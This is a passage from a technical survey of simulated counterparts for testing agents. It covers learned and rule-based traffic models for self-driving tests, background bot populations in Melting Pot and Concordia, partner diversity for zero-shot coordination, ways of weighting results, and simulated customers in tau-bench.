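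The main weakness of IDM is that a car responds only to what is ahead on its own path, so it ignores a vehicle merging from the side until that vehicle is in the way. In Peng and colleagues' test, IDM traffic collided with the tested car at a rate of 2.33%, worse than replay. Its movements were also less varied, scoring 0.84 on a diversity measure, compared with 0.99 for the recordings. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls such drivers overly accommodating, while Peng and colleagues complain that they are uncooperative at junctions. Both descriptions fit because IDM drivers yield to any car in front and ignore other traffic.

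In the driving benchmark nuPlan, IDM cars start from recorded positions and speeds and then react to the tested car, but pedestrians and cyclists do not react. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that they were left non-reactive because their behaviour is hard to model. A pedestrian can therefore walk into the side of a tested car that reaches a crossing earlier than the recorded car did.

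### Models that imitate recorded traffic

A learned traffic model replaces the formula with a neural network trained on recordings. SimNet is a simple example. Write s_t for the positions, headings, sizes and speeds of all road users at step t. The probability of a whole episode is then

p(s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}).

At each step, the program draws a bird's-eye image of each car's surroundings. The network turns each image into a steering angle and a speed, and the program moves the car accordingly. Meanwhile, the tested planner moves its own car. The program uses the new positions to draw the next images, so the car behind the tested car can respond when it brakes.

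This loop also makes the network's errors part of its later inputs. In training, every input comes from real driving, but in simulation a car may end up a few centimetres off the line a human would have taken, and the next prediction starts from there. Recorded drivers were seldom in exactly that position, so the network has less training data for it and its next error may be larger. Suppose each step adds 1 centimetre of error and enlarges the existing error by 2%. After 80 steps, or eight seconds, the car is 1.9 metres off, compared with 0.8 metres if the errors only added up.

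SimNet's average distance from the recorded positions was 0.49 metres after half a second and 2.99 metres after five. The error grew roughly linearly over that period, without accelerating, but the task was made easier by having the tested car follow its recorded path. Training on 100 hours of driving instead of 10 cut the five-second error from 4.28 to 3.19 metres, but training on 1,000 hours cut it only to 2.99. The measure is somewhat harsh, since a simulated driver who overtakes where the recorded one waited scores badly even if both choices were reasonable.

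The failures of learned models are easier to see over a full minute, when Liang found that they drifted into off-road driving, collisions and wrong lanes. Accurate short-term forecasts don't prevent this. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that models with the best prediction accuracy can drive unsafely or unrealistically once they have to react.

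Many newer models choose each movement from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. SMART and TrajTok, which won Waymo's 2024 and 2025 competitions for simulated road users, both work this way. To limit the build-up of errors, developers now often add a second round of training in which the model drives in simulation and learns from the states it reaches. CAT-K does this by imitation, using the recording as a guide. R1Sim uses reinforcement learning with handcrafted rewards for the resulting trajectories, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026).

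All these models need large amounts of recorded traffic with matching maps, but they reproduce lane changes, hesitation and differences between drivers, which IDM does not. They are least reliable in situations missing from the recordings, and a tested car that drives unusually creates such situations.

### Steering the traffic towards a goal or a crash

An imitation model generates typical behavior, so a tester who wants a particular situation has to add a condition. The type of condition differs between models.

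SimNet gives the tester basic control by letting them fix a car's path, such as one that cuts in ahead of the tested car, while the network still chooses the speed from the surrounding traffic. The other two models, VBD and CTG, use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into trajectories. VBD first predicts a destination for each car from the scene and then generates movements that lead there. CTG takes the map and past movements as input and steers the refinement with rules written in a formal language, such as a speed limit that must hold throughout. Published examples show cars behaving as a user specified, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these are a few illustrations, not systematic measurements.

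Lu and colleagues steer simulated traffic towards a particular type of crash. Their model of normal traffic predicts movements from the map and the recent past. A second network learns only from crash states, each described by seven numbers that give the relative position, heading and speed of two vehicles. It compresses each state to five numbers, which form separate clusters for left sideswipes, right sideswipes and front impacts.

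During a simulation, the program checks whether any nearby car's predicted state lies close to the cluster the tester chose. If none does, traffic continues normally. Otherwise, the program picks the closest car and adjusts the traffic model's parameters in 30 small steps, each moving that car's predicted state nearer to the cluster. A limit on the total adjustment is meant to keep the driving plausible.

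In their own tests, Lu and colleagues compared steering with a method that selected whichever predicted movement looked most like the requested crash. On a one-way road, with 1,000 runs per method, steering raised the share of runs that ended in the requested left sideswipe from 1.2% to 14.7%, and in the requested right sideswipe from 0.7% to 11.0%. When the tester requested a front impact, the share of runs that ended in one fell from 1.6% to 0.6% even though collisions overall became more common, so steering mostly caused crashes that the tester had not asked for. At an intersection, all three types increased, to between 3.5% and 5.9%.

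Despite the paper's title, the crashes used for training were artificial. The one-way road crashes were made by taking recorded vehicles that had driven past at different times and placing them together so that they collided. The intersection crashes came from running a traffic model until its cars crashed. A model trained on those intersection crashes learns how simulated drivers fail, which may differ from how people do. The same method could use police or insurance reconstructions, but the results so far show only that it can produce a requested type of crash more often.

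### Placing the road users

Most of these models start from a recorded scene, and many of them never add new agents. Zipfl and colleagues, for example, keep the number of vehicles constant. This matters little over a few seconds, but in a longer run the tested car could drive away from all the traffic it started with.

Generating a scene from scratch requires starting positions as well as movements. SimNet trained a network to add cars to an image of an empty road, then read their positions from the image. TrafficGen, a later system, also used separate models for starting positions and movements. Because the models are separate, the position model may place a car where another is about to turn.

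Mahjourian, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *UniGen*, a Waymo system, instead add road users one at a time and settle each one's whole future before placing the next:

1. The model divides a 120-metre square around the self-driving car into cells about 31 centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that each cell holds the centre of a missing vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The program draws one cell.
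2. From the road layout and everything already in the scene, the model generates the newcomer's size, heading and speed.
3. It predicts 64 possible eight-second trajectories, and the program keeps the most likely.
4. The newcomer and its trajectory become part of the input for the next one.

The researchers trained the model by hiding a random share of the road users in about 69,500 recorded scenes and having the model restore them. It can therefore fill an empty road or add a cyclist to an existing scene.

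On 1,000 test scenes, 4.63% of UniGen's road users collided within eight seconds, compared with 19.05% for TrafficGen and 1.20% in the recordings. (A few collisions in the recordings are probably measurement errors that make two vehicles overlap.) Waymo ran the comparison and switched off TrafficGen's collision check to compare the underlying models, so the gap between the complete systems may be smaller. Combining the two models into one barely changed the collision rate by itself, from 7.71% to 7.69%. Adding the other road users' future trajectories to the input lowered it to 5.21%, and a more detailed view of the road around each newcomer lowered it to 4.63%.

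The 2025 competition described in Waymo's *Scenario Generation* sets a similar task. Entrants receive the map, the traffic-light history, one second of the self-driving car's movement and the number of road users of each type in the recording, so they don't have to decide how busy the road should be. They must generate 32 versions of the scene, each with starting positions, sizes and nine seconds of movement. Generated road users don't correspond to particular recorded ones, so the scoring compares the two groups as a whole.

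In both cases the output includes complete trajectories, fixed in advance. If the tested car brakes early, a UniGen car behind it will drive into it, just as a replayed one would. A closed-loop test can use the generated starting positions, but it then needs a reactive model to control the cars' movements.

### The simulators of 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared six learned models on the scenes where the tested car leaves its recorded path. They retrained all six on the same data and counted only collisions with the tested car that were the simulated car's fault.

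| Traffic model | Approach | Average distance from recording (m) | Collisions per scene | Infeasible accelerations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | repeats the recording | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| MTR | predicts trajectories directly | 2.55 | 0.146 | 0.64 |
| CTG | diffusion steered by rules | 1.94 | 0.620 | 10.87 |
| VBD | diffusion steered by destinations | 1.16 | 0.228 | 0.01 |
| SMART | movement vocabulary | 0.80 | 0.142 | 9.74 |
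| CAT-K | SMART with further training | 0.80 | 0.143 | 10.25 |
| TrajTok | improved vocabulary | 0.83 | 0.141 | 3.23 |

The distances come from a separate run in which the model also controlled the tested car.

The best models caused about one-seventh as many collisions as replay. The order of the top three means little, because they had 371, 374 and 376 collisions over 2,636 scenes. TrajTok, which ranked first, also shares its first author with the benchmark. Its clearer advantage over SMART is that it produces fewer accelerations impossible for a real car. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) addresses the same problem by building a model of vehicle motion into the simulator.

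Models that stayed closer to the recorded traffic did not always react better. MTR strayed further from the recording than CTG but had less than a quarter as many collisions. TrajTok's collision rate was only 0.01 per scene when it also controlled the tested car, because a model that moves every car can coordinate them. The rate was 14 times higher when the tested car was controlled separately. Some of that increase occurs because the tested car follows a path fixed in advance and never brakes for anyone, whereas a real planner would avoid some of these collisions.

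Recent gains on Waymo's realism score, which measures resemblance to recorded traffic, are tiny. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists learned models with scores from 0.7820 to 0.7846. SUMO scored 0.653 in Liang's test, but the comparison is rough because the scoring rules have changed between editions. *RLFTSim* (2026) claims the best performance so far, but it uses the realism score as its training reward, so a high score is weaker evidence of realism than for other models. The score also covers only designated road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* therefore adds a check of every moving vehicle for collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations.

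Peng and colleagues' *nuPlan-R* replaces the cars that nuPlan simulates with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A diffusion model controls the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, and the rest replay their recorded motion. The diffusion model's collision rate with the tested car was 1.45%, compared with 1.75% for Nexus, the model it builds on, and 2.33% for IDM. Its distribution of times to collision was also closer to the recorded data than theirs. These figures come only from the developers.

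The choice of traffic also changes how the tested planners score. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners trained by imitation score between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic but have difficulty adapting to IDM cars. PDM-Closed, which extends IDM, scores above 92 with both. Peng and colleagues retested rule-based, learned and hybrid planners in their own traffic, and report that it shows the strengths of learned planners in complex scenes more clearly than IDM traffic does. One possible reason is that a planner such as PDM-Closed benefits when the counterparts follow the same driving rule as it does, which is also a reason to keep the counterparts' model separate from the planner's.

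## Populations of counterparts when no records exist

Flight and traffic models start from recordings of real flights and driving. No such recordings exist for an assistant that will negotiate with other companies' assistants, because most of those assistants don't exist yet. Even existing activities can have few records. Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve meals together, is a standard test of teamwork between agents. Its public collection of human play has only about 16 joint recordings per kitchen layout, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026).

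When no records of counterparts exist, evaluators write or train a set of policies that behave in different ways. They use this *background population* to fill the places that the tested agent doesn't take.

### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games, with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the share could change overnight if a competitor recalls its product. The cars therefore have to drive well whether or not most of the cars around them are the company's own.

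In the second version, Agapiou and colleagues define a test scenario by four things:

- a substrate factory F, a program that builds a game world with its map, objects and rules;
- a role configuration r = (r₁, …, rₙ), which gives each of the n places a role that determines what a player there can see and do;
- the number N of places for the tested population;
- a background population g, a probability distribution over bots that the developers have never seen.

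The factory builds the game F(r). Policies drawn from the tested population f fill the first N places, and bots drawn from g fill the rest. The score is the mean return of the tested players,

S(f) = (1/N) × ( E[R₁] + … + E[R_N] ),

where R_i is the total reward of player i, and E averages over the draws from f and g and over chance events in the game. This is the expected outcome J again, except that the designer's choice of g replaces the counts from radar data.

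Developers may train agents in the worlds that F builds for as long as they like, but they don't know r, N or g. The score therefore mostly measures how well agents deal with unfamiliar counterparts in worlds they already know.

Because the program draws each tested player independently, a developer can't assign fixed jobs to particular agents. Leibo and colleagues also included tests in which copies of a single policy control every player. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly with copies of themselves. Some had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

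### Visitors and residents

In *visitor mode*, the tested players are in the minority, and the test shows whether they notice the majority's customs and adapt. They are the majority in *resident mode*, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present.

In the game Clean Up, seven players each earn a point for every apple they eat. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing past a certain level of pollution. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would prefer that someone else do it. One visitor scenario puts three tested players with four altruistic bots, which clean a lot and rarely eat. A resident scenario puts four tested players with three free riders, which eat and never clean.

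An invented, simplified game shows how the two modes reward different behaviour. Each minute, every player either cleans or eats. If one player cleans, 5 apples grow, and if two or more clean, 10 grow. The eaters share the apples equally, up to 2 each. The table gives the apples per tested player per minute for three populations.

| Tested population | With four altruists | With three free riders | Mean |
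|---|---|---|---|
| A: never cleans | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B: always sends half its players to clean, rounded down | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| C: sends two players to clean, but only if nobody else is cleaning | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The altruists make 10 apples grow whatever the tested players do, so B wastes the time of the player it sends to the river. With the free riders, A's players and the bots all wait in the orchard and nothing grows. B and C each send two of their four players to clean while the other two eat 2 apples each, so the average is 1 apple per tested player. Only C does as well as possible in both scenarios, because it looks at what the others are doing.

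### Building the bots

A bot that earns points only for apples won't reliably clean a river. Leibo and colleagues therefore reward bots for chosen events in the game, such as cleaning. If a single reward can't produce the behaviour they want, they train a network to perform several simple behaviours on command and add a short script that switches between them. They used this method for a bot that cleans only while other players are cleaning. They test each bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

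These checks don't catch every fault in a scenario. According to the description of one Clean Up scenario in the second version, five bots wait until three players are cleaning before they join in. But the scenario has only two tested players, so the bots could never start cleaning. Either the description or the scenario must be wrong.

The first version had 21 game worlds and about 85 scenarios. The second has over 50 worlds for its 250-odd scenarios.

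### What the baseline agents scored

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each, then tested them in the scenarios. In Collaborative Cooking (a version of Overcooked), Running with Scissors (rock-paper-scissors played on a map) and a paintball version of capture the flag, the agents scored about as badly as an agent that acts at random. In most other games they beat the random agent but fell well short of the best possible result.

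Training scores did not reveal some weaknesses. In experiments with the first version, Leibo and colleagues rewarded some agents for the group's average return instead of their own. In the game Stag Hunt, where a player gains from cooperating only if the other player also cooperates, two of these group-rewarded types did about as well in training as their selfish versions. With unfamiliar bots they scored closer to random, because they had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only group-rewarded agents did significantly better than random.

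V-MPO ranked first overall in the 2021 version, followed by OPRE and A3C, but in the second version an improved A3C ranked first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a component added to A3C, but they also suggest that the added scenarios may be harder for OPRE. If so, the designers changed OPRE's average partly by choosing which scenarios to add.

The way Melting Pot rescales scores can also make weak agents look good. It gives the worst agent in each scenario 0 and the best 1 so that it can average scores across games with different points systems. In the game Coins, the random agent loses so many points that all the others score well. Suppose it loses 200 points, the best agent gains 5 and another agent gains nothing. The agent that gains nothing would score 200/205, or 0.98. The researchers watched the agents play Coins and found that none had learned to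 cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it mostly stayed out of the way of the competent bots.

### The Concordia Contest

The same protocol works for agents that act through language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in Concordia, a simulator in which agents write the actions they attempt and a language model acting as game master determines what happens.

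The contest had five environments. In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit. In Labor Collective Action, workers decide each day whether to strike or work for wages. In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. In Pub Coordination, friends who prefer different pubs try to agree on one. In Reality Show, contestants talk before playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

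The designers based the background agents' strategies, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation, on their own intuition about common human behaviour. The contest therefore can't show how often an agent would meet people who behave this way. Teams spent two months improving their entries on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the 25 final entries in 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and background agents. Every entry used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams could change only the code around it.

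The entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible score, to 1, the best. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 was already a small model in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

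Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to require, to find out what made scenarios hard. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour (a form of norm enforcement). Negotiation, coordination and following conventions had effects in the same range. In a separate analysis, persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best entries from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

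The designers attached the persuasion label to every environment except Haggling, where agents bargain over fruit, so the lower persuasion scores may reflect something else that makes the other four environments harder. The evidence on norm enforcement comes from only two environments, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action.

In the last phase, the top five entries and the baseline played one another. The entry that had led the held-out phase, with an Elo rating of 1588, came last with 1433. The entry that had been fourth, with 1564, won with 1561. Their order in the held-out phase meant little, because a 24-point gap means that the leader should beat the fourth entry only about 53% of the time. The 128-point gap in the last phase means that the winner should beat the former leader about 68% of the time. An agent can evidently do well with the designers' bots and badly with other strong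 entries.

Smith and colleagues also recalculated the held-out ranking from the same games using other methods. The eventual winner came joint second when they counted wins in pairwise comparisons, eighth under a voting rule called ranked pairs, and thirteenth under an experimental method that treats each run separately.

### Choosing partners that require different responses

The designers of Melting Pot and Concordia thought of each type of counterpart themselves. Research on ad hoc teamwork offers a more systematic way to choose partners for cooperative tasks. It starts from the *best response* to a partner, which is the policy that earns the highest reward with that partner. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) describes partners with the same best response as only superficially different.

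In an invented kitchen, the tested agent can either fetch ingredients or serve meals. The table shows how many meals the agent and its partner complete.

| Partner | Tested agent fetches | Tested agent serves |
|---|---|---|
| A: fetches by the left aisle | 4 | 10 |
| B: fetches by the right aisle | 3 | 9 |
| C: serves | 8 | 2 |

An agent that always serves gets the best possible result with A and B, so a test with those two partners can't distinguish it from an agent that watches its partner and adapts. With A and C, the agent that always serves averages 6 meals and the adaptive one averages 9.

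*Best-response diversity* puts a number on this difference. Describe each partner's best response by a list θ of how often it does certain things, such as fetching and serving. For partners i and j, let K_ij be the dot product θ_i · θ_j, which is larger when the two best responses do more of the same things. The diversity of the set is the determinant of the matrix K. The best responses to A and B are both (0, 1), so

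det K = 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0.

The best response to C is (1, 0), so the pair A and C scores 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If θ described the partners' own behaviour, including which aisle they use, the pair A and B would also get a positive score, even though both partners require the same behaviour from the tested agent.

The measure can detect only differences the designer thought to count. If there are more partners than kinds of event in θ, the determinant is always zero, because at least one of the lists must be a combination of the others.

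*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) uses a related idea to generate partners. It looks for the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. In this kitchen, that set has one policy that fetches and one that serves. For each policy in the set, it then trains a partner to which that policy is the best response.

### ZSC-Eval and later tests

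Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, built an evaluation toolkit around best-response diversity. It tests *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without further training. The toolkit prepares partners in four steps:

1. It draws a random preference for certain events, such as picking up plates, and adds it to the game's normal reward.
2. It trains a partner on this combined reward, together with a second agent that gets only the normal reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
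3. It repeats this for many preferences, then searches for a subset of partners whose best responses have the largest determinant.
4. It adds an earlier, less skilled version of each selected partner, with which the best response scores about half as much.

Keeping the normal reward stops partners from sabotaging the task, but it also leaves the population without hostile partners, so the results don't apply to an agent that may meet them.

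The toolkit divides the tested agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with the same partner. In the invented kitchen, an agent that always serves gets 10/10 = 1 with A and 2/8 = 0.25 with C. This keeps a skilled partner from dominating the average just because every agent scores higher with it.

Wang and colleagues checked the toolkit by ranking five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, once with human players and once with each type of simulated partner. A correlation of 1 means the ranking with simulated partners matched the ranking with humans.

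| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained with copies of themselves | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This is encouraging but limited evidence. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, and the same method came last with every set of partners. The agreement is also only about the order of the methods, so it doesn't show that the simulated partners behave like people.

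The results also depended on the kitchen layout. The methods differed little in two popular layouts, but the differences grew when Wang and colleagues added recipes or made players share more equipment. In a football game with three unfamiliar teammates, agents trained only with copies of themselves scored 0.20, while the six other methods scored 0.66 to 0.81. Most of those six scores are too close to rank with confidence.

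Later studies have adopted or extended this approach. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects 12 held-out partners for each layout, from 24 candidates in one cooking game and 60 in another. The tested agent plays five episodes in each of two roles with every partner, or 120 episodes per layout. The paper also runs 300 episodes in a Melting Pot mining game, with only three bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type.

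*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests new teammates and new kitchen layouts separately. If both are new and the agent fails, its score can't show which one caused the failure.

Most of these tests involve two players. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to teams of up to five, in which some players are unfamiliar to the rest. Larger teams are much harder to cover, since 12 partner types can fill the other four places on a team of five in 495 ways, even if no type appears twice.

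Researchers can also recruit people as partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 online participants, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents for $7 plus a bonus of up to $3. Teams scored significantly higher with the paper's adaptive agent than with two agents trained on populations of simulated partners. With human partners, researchers don't have to ask whether a bot is realistic, but paid online players may still differ from the people an agent will work with.

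### What an average over the population means

When results are averaged over a background population, the designer chooses the weights, because nobody has counted how often altruists, free riders or stubborn hagglers will occur in use. This makes the average different from the similar-looking failure rates computed from radar-based encounter models. Designers often weight every scenario or partner equally. Wang and colleagues state that they assume a uniform distribution of partners, but their summary score changes those weights because it averages only the middle half of the results. An agent's complete failures with a few partners may drop out of the score, which is one reason they recommend reporting the spread as well.

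With equal weights, the result depends on how many versions of each type the designer happened to make. In the simplified Clean Up game, population B ranks above A by 1.17 to 1.00. Suppose the designer adds a second scenario with altruists who differ from the first group only in colour. The averages become

A: (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.33,
B: (1.33 + 1.33 + 1) / 3 = 1.22.

A now ranks above B, although neither population has changed its behaviour.

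The same kind of reversal can occur with published win rates between Go programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports that one version of AlphaGo, V, beats another, P, in 70% of games. P always beats a program called Zen, and Zen beats V in 60% of games. Averaged over its two opponents, P wins 65% of games and Zen wins 30%. If the pool contains four copies of V, P's average falls to 44% and Zen's rises to 48%, so Zen ranks above P even though it never beats P.

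Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which chooses the weights with a game. One player picks a mix of agents to get high scores, and an opponent picks a mix of counterparts to keep those scores low. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its mix, and each agent's rating is its average score against the opponent's mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. Applied directly to the Go win rates, it gives V a weight of 62.5%, P 12.5% and Zen 25%. Four copies of V would share the 62.5%, so the ratings would stay the same.

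Those ratings are all 50%, which fairly describes programs that beat one another in a circle but doesn't help anyone choose between them. In the Clean Up example, the opponent puts all its weight on the free riders, because every population scores lower with them than with the altruists. A gets 0, while B and C both get 1, and C's better result with the altruists no longer counts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging can end up judging agents on only a few tasks, even when plenty of other data is available.

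Nash averaging also works only for two players with directly opposed interests, which excludes most of Melting Pot. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against copies to games with any number of players and mixed motives. Such games can have many Nash equilibria with no obvious way to choose between them, and finding even one can be very hard. The method instead uses a joint plan for all the players, under which no player would gain on average by switching to a single fixed strategy. Among the possible plans, it looks for those that make switching least attractive. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, which is at most zero.

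A rating that ignores copies discards useful information when the copies reflect real frequencies. If nine out of ten assistants in a market run on the same model, an agent's performance with that model should have a weight of nine-tenths in its expected result.

When the frequencies are unknown, a tester can still work out how much a ranking depends on them. If the altruist scenario has weight w and the free-rider scenario has weight 1 − w, population A averages 2w and B averages 1 + w/3, so A ranks above B only if w is greater than 0.6. C averages 1 + w, which is at least as high as both for every w from 0 to 1, so a developer choosing among the three populations can pick C without knowing how common altruists are.

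## Simulated users and trading partners for language-model agents

A customer-service agent needs counterparts that can hold a conversation, unlike the trained bots in Melting Pot, which move around a game world. Evaluators usually use a second language model for this, as in the Concordia Contest. They write a description of a customer, negotiator or seller, and the model generates that person's side of the conversation.

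### A simulated customer books a flight

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The agent gets the company's rules and a set of tools (functions that read or change database records). A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see.

In one airline task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Suppose the instruction also gives a customer number, a gift card to pay with and a refusal to leave before noon, and describes the customer as curt. (These details are invented.) The test could then run as follows:

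1. The customer model asks for a flight to Seattle and volunteers nothing else.
2. The agent asks for the customer number and the date, reads the customer's profile and searches for flights.
3. It offers one flight at 9 a.m. and another at 1 p.m. The customer model compares them with its instruction and picks the later one.
4. The agent asks about payment, gets the customer's consent and calls the tool that writes the reservation into the database.
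5. The customer model has nothing left to ask for, so it produces a marker that ends the conversation.
6. A program compares the database with the one that a correct booking would have produced.

The agent passes only if the two databases are identical and its messages contain any information the instruction called for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). This check requires every task to have a single correct outcome. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the designers aimed for this when they wrote the instructions.

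The check also depends on the customer model following its instruction. If the model ignores the part about noon and accepts the 9 a.m. flight, the agent fails for booking the flight the customer chose. And if the company's rules forbid the customer's only request, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing may pass, just like one that politely refuses.

The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer have tools. For example, only the customer may be able to restart the phone, so the agent has to explain the step and find out whether it worked.

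Scores depend on which model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 77.8% for the newer GPT-5.2 on the full 165 tasks. A gap of a few points between two agents' scores may therefore reflect only a difference in the models playing the customer.

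### Users who are hard to help

Most simulated customers are easy to work with. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulator for four kinds that are not:

- Some ask for the impossible. A language model reads the original goal and adds three requests that the agent's tools don't support, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
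- Some digress. They bring up personal interests that have nothing to do with the task, and complain if the agent ignores them.
- Some lose patience when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information it needs but hasn't finished. They insult, threaten or hurry the agent. An outburst becomes more likely with each such event.
- Some send incomplete messages, either a few bare words or a sentence cut off in the middle.

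These simulated customers may withhold a fact for a while, but they always provide it eventually. A tracking program lists what the agent still needs to know, and the researchers repeat any run in which something essential never came up. This makes it fairer to blame the agent for a failure, but the tests don't cover real customers who never mention an important detail.

The table shows success rates on 157 τ-bench tasks, with four attempts at each.

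| Agent | Cooperative (%) | Impossible requests (%) | Digressions (%) | Impatience (%) | Incomplete messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235b | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Each figure comes from 628 runs, so the standard errors are 2 percentage points or less. Digressions lowered every agent's success rate, while impatience and incomplete messages made no measurable difference to GPT-4.1-mini. Averaged over these results and those from a simpler set of booking tasks, digressions reduced an agent's successes by 29%, incomplete messages by 18%, impossible requests by 12% and impatience by 11%. All five agents are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may cope better.

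A combination of difficult customer behaviours can lower an agent's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell by 0.4 points with impatient customers and 6.0 with customers who digressed, but by 11.7 with customers who were impatient and also digressed. Some of the loss may come from the test's limit of 30 steps per task, because replying to small talk and apologising to angry customers use up steps. Shim and colleagues judged 30 steps to be enough, but a higher limit might still shrink the differences.

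Prompting a customer model to be difficult has less effect than using the full simulator, which has separate components to produce each behaviour. On the booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when the customer model was only prompted to digress and send incomplete messages, and 76.1% of the time with the full simulator. Human judges also found the full simulator more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

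Agents can learn to handle difficult customers. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers completed 91.6% of booking tasks for cooperative customers, but only 61.2% for customers who made impossible requests. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the rate for impossible requests to 85.7%. The same simulator generated the customers for training and testing, so the gain may be smaller with real people.

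*ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for online-shop support, varied three traits of its simulated customers. GPT-4o solved 58.3% of tasks when customers were calm, patient and clear, and 40.0% when they were angry, impatient and vague. Changing one trait at a time lowered the rate to 55.0% for anger, 48.1% for impatience and 45.0% for vagueness. The experiment used 20 tasks chosen because the customer's persona strongly affected them, so the average effect over the whole benchmark is probably smaller.

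All these figures apply when every customer is difficult. If one customer in ten digresses and the rest cooperate, GPT-4.1-mini's loss of 6 points falls to 0.6. *AgentWorld* (2026) lets testers choose the mix. It describes each customer by five personality scores between 0 and 1, plus optional traits such as patience, and can generate a population with many impatient people. But the scores don't show how many of a company's real customers are impatient.

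### Bargaining with unfamiliar agents

A purchasing assistant may not know the model, instructions or code behind the assistant it negotiates with. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studied such unfamiliar agents in two games with known payoffs.

In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and send a message with each offer. Delay reduces what they get. If an agent's payoff shrinks by 10% per round, $5,000 agreed two rounds from now is worth $5,000 × 0.9² = $4,050, so the agent should prefer $4,200 now.

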